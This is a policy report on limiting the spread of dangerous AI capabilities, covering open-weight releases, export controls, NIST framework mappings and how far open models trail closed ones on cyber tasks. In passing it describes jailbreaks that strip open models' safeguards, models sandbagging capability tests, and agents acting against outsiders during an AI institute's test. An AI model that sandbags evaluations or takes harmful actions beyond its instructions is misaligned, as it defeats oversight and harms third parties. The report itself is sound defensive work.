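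The result also depends on which existing models are used for comparison. A hosted model may be just as good at the attack, but its filters block most people from using it for that purpose. Publishing an equally capable model without those filters would add risk, even though the best available score would stay the same.

### Testing and staging a release

Because anyone can remove an open model's safeguards, a developer has to test what the model can do without them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Toh and Jain would base decisions about access to a model partly on whether outsiders can remove its safeguards. If they can, or if the developer hasn't tested for this, fewer people would get the model until the developer supplied better evidence.

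A developer can also offer the model on its own servers first and publish the weights later. During the hosted period, it can watch for unexpected uses, repair safeguards or cancel the release of the weights. According to NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Anthony Barrett recommended to NTIA that developers take this approach and publish the weights only if no substantial harm appeared over a sufficient period. A hosted period without harm is limited evidence that publishing is safe, however, because hosted users cannot alter the weights freely and serious attackers may wait for the download.

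A third choice is to let only vetted researchers download the weights. This gives them more freedom than a hosted service, but the weights can leak, as LLaMA's did. If 500 people received the files and each independently had a 0.5% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be about 92%. A developer can reduce this risk by approving fewer people, or by letting researchers examine the weights on its own machines, though they then depend on the developer for access.

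Developers disagree on when to use these steps. Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025 that one company could publish, with little testing, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models encourages open-weight developers to concentrate on safeguards before release because monitoring afterwards is difficult.

### What people gain from open weights

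A hospital that runs a model on its own computers can analyse patient records without sending them to an AI company. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya lists sensitive data, regulated work and authorised security testing among the legitimate uses of open models. Some hosted services offer strong privacy terms, but customers have to trust the provider to honour them.

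Local control of a model also protects users from other people's decisions. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, its customers lost access overnight, whereas they could have kept a model they had downloaded. Released weights cannot be recalled, which lets businesses keep useful models but also lets criminals keep dangerous ones. Communities can also adapt an open model to a language or subject that large companies neglect.

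Researchers need weights for experiments that a hosted service does not allow, such as examining a model's internal processing or training it to misbehave. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 enabled independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. The self-replication tests by Air and colleagues and the fine-tuning attacks by Hossain and colleagues also depended on open weights.

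Open models also increase competition, because any company with enough hardware can host them and customers can switch between hosts. In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan writes that three providers account for about 88% of the AI that American businesses use through APIs. Kostanyan works for Reflection, a company that develops open-weight models and would gain if this share fell. Open models can create price competition even if the very best model is closed, because many tasks don't need the best model.

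Independent testers and other defenders who are shut out of the upper tiers of trusted access programmes can use an open-weight model instead and remove its refusals. Attackers get the same model, so the effect on security depends on whether defenders can find and repair flaws faster than attackers can use them. A software company can send its users a patch within days, but developing, testing and distributing vaccines against a new virus takes much longer.

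### The dispute of summer 2026

Within a day of its release on 16 July, Kimi K3 overtook Fable 5 on a widely watched leaderboard for website coding, according to The Wire China. Reports followed that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

On 24 July a group of technology companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It compares open weights to the open-source software that now supports most of the internet and many US military systems. According to CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*, the original signatories were Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, IBM and more than 20 other companies, and OpenAI joined days later. The signatories rejected a ban and wanted narrower legal and commercial rules to deal with any unlawful copying of models. Many of them have a commercial interest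 in open models, including Nvidia, which sells the chips that run them.

Three days later Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic, which sells access to closed models and would benefit from less competition. He said Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that a ban on use by American businesses would do nothing about misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He instead wanted tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

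The two sides therefore agreed about a ban but disagreed about how open weights affect security. The letter's signatories argued that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thought the opposite at least as likely, and gave biology as the main example, because an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while defence takes years. Amodei wanted tests before release to settle such questions. Tests can measure how much a model would help an attacker, but not how quickly defenders will respond.

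Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that a mandatory review of open models has no force unless the government bans the models that fail it. The journalist Tony Peng, quoted in the article, objects that people share published weights around the world within minutes, so a US ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. This objection is strongest for weights that are already public. If the government tests a model before release and has jurisdiction over the developer, a ban can prevent the weights from being published.

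Other writers worry about rules that apply in only one country. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open systems are not inherently less secure, and that penalising them in the US would let other countries take the lead in open models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, accepts that open weights pose special risks but wants the US government to make developing safer open models a national priority, because most of the capable ones are now Chinese. Safer American models would help only where people chose them over more dangerous ones.

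### American policy from 2024 to 2026

NTIA considered three policies in 2024: restricting open weights, monitoring them, and accepting or promoting them. It thought restrictions might make it harder for criminals and rival states to build on American models, but could also slow safety research and drive talent abroad. Restrictions would also not prevent some serious harms, because people were already making sexual images of children using open models with far fewer than 10 billion parameters, the minimum in the government's definition of a powerful model. NTIA chose monitoring, which avoids these drawbacks but requires the government to keep enough experts and information to spot a danger in time.

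In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration put export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. According to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*, the rule did not cover open-weight models or closed models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration announced in May that it would withdraw the rule. According to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025), Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested in August that the United States export open-weight models rather than restrict them.

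After Kimi K3 appeared, officials became much less welcoming towards Chinese open models. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought it almost certain that the administration would add some Chinese companies to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to them. In September the law and policy site Lawfare reported that officials were considering such a listing for Moonshot and an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table".

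American developers might challenge limits on publishing their own weights as restrictions on free speech. Some US courts have treated software source code as protected expression, and several groups told NTIA that the same reasoning could cover weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections from the start.

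### Where export controls can still act

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work once weights are public, but only at the right chokepoints, places that a model or its users have to pass through. Published files are a poor place to apply controls. American export rules generally exempt published technology, and *The Open Weight Paradox*, a LessWrong essay, attributes the exemption for open weights to the difficulty of enforcing any control after publication.

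Governments can impose controls before a developer releases a model's weights. China proposed controls of this kind on 16 October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some that can write and modify malicious software on their own. It applies when a company deploys a model abroad that contains restricted technology. It exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports.

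The draft also exempts access through APIs, websites and apps, the kind of access the US government tried to control with its June order on Fable and Mythos. A Chinese company could therefore keep selling foreigners access to a restricted model, but would need a licence to send them the model itself. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (CNAS, 2026) described the draft as a possible shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models. The Chinese commerce ministry had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July to discuss curbs on overseas access, including a possible ban on the public release of their best models.

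In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) expect China to settle on three tiers: free release for basic models, security review for frontier models, and domestic use only for the most sensitive. Such a system would limit the spread of new Chinese models more than any American ban could, because Beijing can give orders to the developers. American companies would also face less pressure from free competitors.

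Governments can also restrict access to computing power. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule closes off a way for Chinese developers to rent chips they cannot buy. It does not mention published weights, but it could slow the training of the next open model and make a very large one like Kimi K3 harder to run at scale. It has little effect on small models that fit on a laptop.

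Governments can also pressure the companies that distribute or serve a model. If American hosting sites and cloud providers were liable for a Chinese model, most would probably remove it, and ordinary businesses would stop using it. Users could still download it from a foreign site. An Entity List designation would affect Moonshot's purchases from American suppliers, but not the copies of Kimi K3 already in circulation.

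The effect of these measures depends partly on what other models are available. Lawfare recounts that on 13 June, the day after the US order against Anthropic, the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether controlling one provider controls a capability or only determines who can get it easily. Just Security accepts that export controls can gain time, but doubts that they can determine which country leads in AI when developers everywhere can build on open models.

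## How the controls fit the NIST MAP and MANAGE functions

Export controls bind companies by law, but a developer chooses most of the other controls for itself. It has to decide which capabilities need them, how much risk to accept and what to do when a control fails. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department, publishes general guidance for such decisions. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary and open to organisations of any size in any sector. It has four functions:

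- **GOVERN** sets up policies, roles and accountability.
- **MAP** identifies risks in the context where people will use a system.
- **MEASURE** tests and tracks those risks.
- **MANAGE** decides on a response and carries it out.

The functions divide into 72 numbered subcategories, of which 18 belong to MAP and 13 to MANAGE. Each describes an outcome, and the organisation works out the method. MANAGE 2.4, for example, calls for a way to deactivate a system whose behaviour is inconsistent with its intended use. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) says that the actions are not a checklist and that organisations may apply only some of them, in almost any order.

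### NIST's text and other people's readings of it

None of the MAP or MANAGE subcategories mentions proliferation, jailbreaks or model weights, so anyone who uses the subcategories to control the spread of a capability has to interpret how they apply.

NIST publishes a Playbook of suggested actions for each subcategory, and organisations can use as many or as few as they like. It also publishes *profiles*, which adapt the framework to a particular technology or setting. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually known as the Generative AI Profile, lists 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. One is that generative AI lowers the barriers to cyberattacks by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws. The profile notes that risks vary with the level of access to a model and the availability of its weights.

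Its suggested actions mainly concern governance, the origin of content, testing before deployment and disclosure of incidents, because NIST's working group limited itself to those subjects. NIST also left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. In July 2024, those risks may have included a model that could attack every major operating system, but Anthropic had such a model by April 2026.

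People outside NIST can write profiles too. The best-known profile for large general-purpose models comes from the University of California, Berkeley, and its recommendations are not NIST's.

### What MAP asks

MAP 1.1 calls for an organisation to document a system's intended purposes, likely settings and users, and possible good and bad effects. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to software maintainers in April, intending them to use it to repair flaws. A thief with a maintainer's login would be an unintended but foreseeable user. NIST's introduction to MAP covers this case because it includes the risks of use beyond what the organisation intended.

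The Berkeley profile, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), calls on developers to identify reasonably foreseeable misuse and abuse under MAP 1.1, including help with the proliferation of cyber, chemical and biological weapons.

Under MAP 1.5, an organisation should set and record its risk tolerance, which is how much risk it is ready to bear to achieve its aims. OpenAI had a documented threshold of this kind, the "High" level in its safety policy, when it decided whether to publish gpt-oss.

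NIST does not set a risk tolerance, but it says that development and deployment should stop safely if a system presents an unacceptable level of risk, for instance because catastrophic risks are present. It also warns that trying to eliminate all risk can be counterproductive. Anthropic made a similar argument in June when it objected to recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak. The administration thought the same jailbreak unacceptable, and the framework would not have settled which of them was right.

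MAP 4 covers a system's components, including those from other organisations. An agent may combine one company's model with another's scaffold, plus tools, stored logins and a shared memory. Each component can let a capability spread in a different way, and a test of the model alone would miss a password left in the shared memory. NIST emphasises legal risks, such as infringing someone else's intellectual property, but also asks for a record of the controls on each component.

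Under MAP 5.1, organizations identify the likelihood and size of each possible impact, using evidence such as past use, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. This includes beneficial impacts, so an entry for Mythos Preview would list the flaws that Project Glasswing's members found.

Likelihood is the hardest part to fill in, because neither published incidents nor pre-release tests give a reliable figure. The Berkeley profile warns of *sandbagging*, in which a model performs below its ability when tested for dangerous capabilities. NIST accepts that some risks are hard to measure and notes that this does not make them high or low.

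### What MANAGE asks

Under MANAGE 1.1, the organisation decides whether the system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should proceed. NIST's *Manage*, the Playbook section on this function, describes formally weighing a system's risks against its benefits as standard practice. A developer that uses staged release has to repeat this decision at every stage, because each adds users who may differ from earlier users.

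MANAGE 1.3 lists four responses to a high-priority risk. A developer can *mitigate* it by adding a classifier, *avoid* it by not releasing the model, *transfer* it through insurance or a contract, or *accept* it. Transferring works poorly against proliferation because a contract can make a customer pay for an attack launched from its account, but it doesn't reduce the number of people who can use the capability.

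Under MANAGE 1.4, developers document the remaining risk to end users and to "downstream acquirers", the organisations that obtain the system from them. A company obtaining an open-weight model could learn from this record that anyone can remove the model's refusals. But a hospital attacked with the model is neither an acquirer nor an end user, so a developer that followed only the wording of 1.4 could leave out the people most likely to be harmed. Other parts of the framework do cover outsiders. MAP 5 includes harm to society, and MANAGE 4.3 includes telling affected communities about incidents.

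In MANAGE 2.4, NIST also asks the organisation to assign responsibility for switching a system off. A developer can switch off a hosted model, as Anthropic did in June, but not the copies that others run from published weights.

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued more detailed advice on stopping agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), whose title uses the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, sets out ten voluntary practices. They include monitoring for unexpected activity, protecting the monitors, keeping evidence, checking that containment works before restarting an agent, notifying the government, and sharing information publicly.

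These practices cover significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. AISI's July incident, in which agents acted against outsiders during a test, appears to qualify. Air and colleagues' self-replication experiment does not qualify because they told the agents to copy themselves, and a jailbreak by a malicious user would be excluded for the same reason. A developer therefore needs a separate plan for misuse.

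MANAGE 3 concerns the risks an organisation takes on from others. For example, a company building a product on a downloaded Qwen model would check where its copy came from, follow reports of newly discovered weaknesses and record its own safeguards. The subcategories provide much less guidance on the risks an organisation creates for others, including what the original developer owes to people affected by altered copies of its model.

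MANAGE 4 covers monitoring after deployment, including user feedback, appeals, incident response and decommissioning. The trusted access programmes are stronger on monitoring than on appeals.

### Matching the six routes to actions

The next table matches these subcategories to the six routes by which a capability can spread. The matching is an interpretation and does not come from NIST.

| Route | MAP question | MANAGE action | Control | Evidence that it worked |
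|---|---|---|---|---|
| New users | Who might get in besides the intended users? (1.1) | Mitigate misuse (1.3); close accounts (2.4) | Account checks (see *Limiting who can use a model*) and classifiers (see *Giving different users different versions of one model*) | Partial. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique Amazon found over 99% of the time, but UK AISI had found another jailbreak within hours |
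| Less protected deployments | Where will the model run, and on whose platform? (1.1, 4) | Decide separately on each deployment (1.1) | Refusals trained into the weights, and conditions for each platform | Good in one case. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2.0% of requests for advanced attack techniques without its filters and 1.5% with them |
| Agents and running copies | What tools, logins and helpers can an agent reach? (1.1, 4) | Stop the agent (2.4); monitor it (4.1) | Least privilege and expiring logins (see *Limiting what agents and running copies can pass on*) | Mixed. AISI contained its incident about an hour after discovering it, but agents had already acted against outsiders in 10 of 122 runs |
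| Fine-tuned versions | Who can change the weights, and what could they add? (1.1, 5.1) | Test the worst case before release (1.1); refuse risky training jobs (1.3) | Audits of training jobs, and filtered training data (see *How fine-tuning removes safeguards and adds capabilities*) | Partial. An auditing agent caught 56.2% of disguised attacks on a hosted service; filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining |
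| Models trained on outputs | What could another developer learn from the answers? (5.1) | Mitigate collection (1.3); close linked accounts (2.4) | Detection of account networks, and hidden reasoning (see *How a model's outputs can train another model*) | Weak. Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts it linked to Alibaba, and the traffic soon moved to others |
| Copies of the weights | Who can read the files, and what could a thief do with them? (1.1, 5.1) | Avoid the risk by not publishing (1.3) | Weight security (see *Released and stolen model weights*) | Hard to judge, because developers keep the details private. Takedown notices did not stop the spread of LLaMA |

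Most of this evidence concerns how well a control performed its immediate task, such as how many disguised training jobs it caught. A control can succeed at that task without reducing harm if attackers use another model.

Deactivation can do little about the last two routes, so the developer has to do more to address them before release, when deciding whether to proceed.

### A worked entry in a risk register

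Many organisations keep a *risk register*, a list of risks with an owner and a planned response for each. Suppose a developer hosts a model that can find and exploit software flaws, and offers it to 2,000 approved accounts. A completed entry might look like this, with invented figures throughout:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Someone uses an approved account to build an exploit and attacks an outside organisation with it |
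| Owner | Head of security; the board must approve any change in tolerance |
| Intended use (MAP 1.1) | Maintainers and professional testers examine systems they have permission to test |
| Foreseeable misuse (MAP 1.1) | Stolen keys, resold access, contractors who exceed their job, an agent that attacks the wrong target |
| Tolerance (MAP 1.5) | At most one serious attack every four years, or 0.25 a year |
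| Components (MAP 4) | The developer's model and classifiers, a cloud host, an outside identity-checking service, customers' own tools |
| Likelihood without extra controls (MAP 5.1) | People misuse 0.5% of accounts a year, or 10 accounts; 10% of those cases lead to a serious attack, or one a year |
| Size of impact (MAP 5.1) | About $3 million per attack on average, mostly for outsiders; far more if it hits a hospital or power company |
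| Benefit (MAP 5.1) | Customers repair about 1,500 serious flaws a year with the model's help |
| Decision (MANAGE 1.1) | Proceed with hosted access only; decide again before adding accounts or upgrading the model |
| Response (MANAGE 1.3) | Mitigate with keys that expire daily, approved internet addresses and faster review of flagged sessions; avoid publishing the weights; accept what remains |
| Likelihood with extra controls | People misuse 0.25% of accounts, or five; 4% of those cases lead to a serious attack, or 0.2 a year |
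| Remaining risk (MANAGE 1.4) | Closing an account does not disable an exploit its user has saved; tell customers and publish a summary for everyone else |
| Deactivation (MANAGE 2.4) | The engineer on duty can close an account within ten minutes and the whole service within an hour; rehearse every three months |
| Third parties (MANAGE 3) | The cloud host reports break-ins within a day; the developer checks a sample of the identity service's approvals each month |
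| Monitoring (MANAGE 4) | Staff review flagged sessions daily, hear appeals within two days, and warn the owners of any software under attack |
| Reopen the entry if | Someone publishes a broad jailbreak, people misuse more than three accounts in three months, or an open-weight model matches the capability |

The extra controls reduce the expected number of serious attacks from one a year to 0.2, just inside the tolerance. The expected cost falls from $3 million a year to $600,000. But the decision depends on estimates that the developer can't check well in advance. If faster review lowered the share of misuse that leads to an attack to 8% and no further, the expected number would be 0.4 a year and the developer would exceed its tolerance. Halving the number of accounts would bring it back to 0.2, but would shut out 1,000 customers, nearly all of them honest.

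The risk register needs a separate entry for harm to outsiders. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announces draft guidance on expressing technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them with other risks. If the developer counted only its own losses, it might record an attack on a hospital as minor reputational damage.

Theft of the weights should have a separate entry, because the deactivation plan and most of the responses in this one would not work on a stolen copy.

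### What the Berkeley profiles add

Barrett and colleagues wrote version 1.1 of their profile mainly for developers of the largest general-purpose models. NIST lets organisations choose among its subcategories, but the profile sets a minimum of high-priority steps. Under the profile, developers should set thresholds that rule out unacceptable risks, use adversarial testing to look for dangerous capabilities, and recheck these steps at each major decision to proceed. The profile also lists structured access and staged release, which NIST's subcategories don't mention, among the controls that can reduce risk.

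Two of its recommendations are that developers give a system only the capabilities its purpose requires and apply least privilege to what the system can access. A model that answers questions about train times, for instance, does not need to be able to write exploits or log in to the signalling system. This advice is harder to follow for a general-purpose coding model, because the skills that let it repair a flaw also help it exploit one.

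The profile is stricter about open weights than NIST's text is. It recommends that a developer planning to publish weights first offer the model through a service the developer controls. Anthony Barrett, the profile's first author, gave NTIA the same advice. The profile also warns that once weights have been released or leaked, the developer cannot decommission the systems that other people build with them. The developer of an open model therefore cannot carry out part of MANAGE 2.4, and has to take that into account when it makes the decision under MANAGE 1.1.

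Barrett and colleagues also assign each task to whichever organisation has the information and ability to do it, especially if it has much more of either than others in the supply chain. By that rule, the original developer should run fine-tuning attacks on an open model before release, since nobody else can do so in time. A company that later hosts the model should watch for misuse on its own servers, because the original developer cannot see the requests.

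Version 1.1 left agents largely to future work. Berkeley followed it with a separate profile for agents in February 2026.

### NIST's draft guidelines on misuse

NIST has also drafted guidance specifically on deliberate misuse. U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as NIST AI 800-1, covers models that could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop weapons, among other harms. It sets out seven objectives, which correspond only loosely to the framework's functions:

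| Objective in AI 800-1 | Closest part of the framework |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify potential misuse risk | MAP 1.1 and 5.1 |
| 2. Plan to manage it | MAP 1.5 and MANAGE 1.3 |
| 3. Protect the model from unauthorised access, if necessary | MANAGE 1.3 |
| 4. Measure the risk of each deployment | MEASURE |
| 5. Mitigate the risk before deployment | MANAGE 1.1 and 1.3 |
| 6. Monitor and respond to misuse | MANAGE 2.4 and 4 |
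| 7. Disclose how the organisation manages misuse risk | GOVERN 4.2 and MANAGE 4.3 |

The matches in the right-hand column are again an interpretation. The subcategories under MAP and MANAGE do not mention the security of model weights, and the third objective is the closest NIST comes to asking for it.

AI 800-1 also assigns roles to organisations that the original developer does not control. Cloud companies can help protect weights. Sites that host models can forbid misuse in their terms of service and look for evidence of it. Companies that adapt a model should manage the risks their changes create. These suggestions cover more of the six routes than MANAGE 3 does, but a site that hosts models with their refusals removed is free to ignore them.

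In the draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute describes safeguards as often brittle and notes that few techniques exist for judging whether they would hold up in real conditions. It adds that most serious harm requires a series of tasks and that a model makes only some of them easier, so an attacker with a perfect weapon design may still lack the materials to build it.

The draft uses marginal risk as its measure. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, more than 70 experts commented on the first draft, and the second then put more emphasis on this measure, adapted the guidelines to open-weight developers, and added appendices on cybersecurity and on chemical and biological misuse.

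NIST released this second draft on 15 January 2025 and accepted comments until 15 March. Five days after the release, President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for such guidelines. The draft also cites an act of Congress, so it did not depend on the order alone, but it is only a draft, and its guidelines are voluntary.

### The draft of version 2.0

On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the whole framework, the Super Intelligence Risk Management Framework 2.0, which keeps both MAP and MANAGE. *AI Risk Management Framework Updated* (gHale, 2026), an article on an industrial security news site, reports that the draft keeps the structure of four functions and 72 subcategories. The draft is also compatible with version 1.0, so organisations that already use the framework should not have to change much.

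The draft focuses more on generative AI and agents, ties the functions more closely to the stages of a system's life, and clarifies the roles of different organisations. Clearer roles could help limit proliferation, because capabilities often spread where one organisation's responsibility ends and another's begins. The draft also puts more emphasis on using risk management to gain the benefits of AI.

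Some of the changes come from the White House, whose 2025 AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to a note added to the online version of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). MAP 1.2 in version 1.0 asks for demographic diversity among the people who assess a system, so its wording is a likely candidate for change. The subcategories that matter most for controlling spread don't depend on any of these subjects.

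NIST is taking comments until 8 February 2027 and may revise the text afterwards. Until it publishes a final version, version 1.0 is the only settled text for organisations to work from.

### Where the framework has little hold

NIST's framework is voluntary, so NIST can't fine a company for ignoring it. The framework states that using it will not by itself create the right incentives, which have to come from senior managers and sometimes from culture change across an industry. A customer contract or a law could make the framework binding. Otherwise, a developer that expects to lose business to a less careful rival can skip any subcategories that would delay its release.

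A developer can also follow every subcategory and still release a dangerous model. In the register example, the developer would accept 0.2 serious attacks a year because it had set its tolerance at 0.25. A rival with a tolerance of one attack a year could skip all the extra controls. Both would have mapped the risk, documented their tolerance and made a decision, as NIST asks. If ten developers each accepted 0.2 attacks a year, the public would face a total of two a year, which no company's register would show.

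The framework works least well on people outside the organisation that applies it. A thief with stolen weights, or a rival collecting answers through false accounts, has no reason to follow MAP. NIST observes that even among cooperative companies, those in charge of one part of a system's development often cannot fully see or control the other parts. More than 400 people from government, industry and research discussed AI incidents at a NIST workshop in May 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the remaining work.

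## Whether limiting the spread reduces harm

A developer could follow every part of NIST's framework, keep a capability from everyone it meant to exclude, and still prevent no harm because the attackers used a different model. The argument for limiting the spread of a capability therefore needs more than controls that work. It has five premises:

1. Some capabilities do more harm as more people hold them.
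2. The controls bind the people of most concern.
3. The delay lasts long enough to matter.
4. Defenders use the delay.
5. The gains exceed the losses to defenders, research and competition.

All five have to be true of the same capability at the same time. Someone who is 80% confident in each, and thinks they are independent, should be about 33% confident in the whole argument.

### More people who could attack

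An attack needs somebody who is able and willing to carry it out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 100,000 people who have a capability would use it for an attack in a given year. That rate would produce one attack a century if 1,000 vetted professionals had the capability, and 100 a year if ten million account holders had it. According to *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), AI developers, in their own reports, and government institutes now treat a major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack that uses AI as a credible concern.

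The people who gain access to AI capabilities include defenders as well as attackers. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that wide access to cyber capabilities could favour defenders. They far outnumber attackers, own more computing power and control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before releasing it. Skilled, well-funded attackers could already break into any organisation, so they gain less from AI. Saxe also notes that AI tools for deceiving people had been widely available for years without transforming attackers' work.

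Saxe wrote that in July, before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that Britain's cyber agency reported in November. Lambert (2026) reconsidered the subject in October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, after a wave of critical flaws that some people called "Black October" became public. Lambert describes it as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, but also thinks the strain on emergency responders looks like a sign that the system is working. A count of published flaws can't settle the question, because it also rises when defenders search harder.

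Having more defenders than attackers helps only if the defenders can act in time. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, says that systems that stop one attack can then stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Whether limiting the spread reduces harm therefore depends on the capability, and especially on how quickly the people under attack can respond.

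### Which attackers the controls stop

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) separates sophisticated adversaries, such as a state agency or an organised criminal group, from opportunistic ones. Sophisticated adversaries can steal weights, distil a hosted model, buy resold access or download a comparable foreign model. Saxe doubts that attackers will rely much on closed models, because dedicated teams watch those models and block misuse, while open-weight models are only months behind and anyone can remove their safety training.

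Tests of recent open-weight models support Saxe on this point. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but a government test of the previous version had similar results. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most openly malicious questions about cyberattacks but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit.

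The premise that limiting the spread of a capability reduces harm is much stronger for opportunists. Even a weak obstacle, such as a refusal or a request for a passport, can stop someone who won't look for another way to get the capability. Safeguards that an expert could strip from an open model in minutes may still deter people who don't know how to remove them or don't bother to.

MacCarthy, writing for Tech Policy Press, extends this reasoning to bans on dangerous open-weight models. MacCarthy answers the complaint that only law-abiding people would obey a ban by pointing out that governments also outlaw guns and copyright infringement, knowing that some people will break the law. Most users need a site to download a model from and rented machines to run it on, and the companies that provide these, including Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are subject to American law. A ban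 could therefore make a dangerous model unattractive even if copies survived. This works better for a model that needs a data centre than for one that fits on a laptop, and MacCarthy accepts that a ban could not be enforced against hosts abroad without cooperation from countries such as China.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Withholding a model delays opportunists only until somebody publishes a similar one. The lag between the best closed and the best open-weight models therefore roughly measures how long that delay can last.

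Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index. In May 2026 it reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. By October, Barry had applied Epoch's method to cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 in July, having earlier assessed the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, covers tests from the summer, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) extends the coverage to December. For *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the best open-weight score on 3 December and found the date when a public closed model first reached it.

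| Source and date | Open-weight model | Type of test | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available since January | General | 4 on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 |
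| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Long simulated attacks | About 5 |

The sources disagree about whether the gap is wider in cybersecurity than in general. CAISI found it narrower for GLM-5.2, while Epoch's two figures suggest that it is wider. They agree that the gap is roughly a few months, and less than a year. AISI measured a cyber gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, and its December results suggest that the gap has stayed about the same since July.

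The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind on Raschka's measure, while Chinese open-weight models were less far behind. A rule that bound only American developers would not change the Chinese gap.

### Why the gap depends on the test

A developer can train a model, deliberately or by accident, on public test questions. A LessWrong analysis, *how far behind are open models*, compared results on 17 benchmarks and estimated that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. CAISI's results show a similar pattern in software work. GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Mythos Preview 90% on a well-known public benchmark, but on a private benchmark that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%.

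Differences between models are also harder to see on easy tests. On one set of school mathematics competition problems, GLM-5.2 scored 95.5% and Mythos Preview scored 97.7%, both too close to 100% for the test to distinguish the models well.

Real attacks also usually require an attacker to complete many steps. If one model succeeds at each step 95% of the time and another 99% of the time, their scores on a benchmark of single steps will differ by only four percentage points. But the weaker model would complete 32 steps in a row 19% of the time, and the stronger one 72%.

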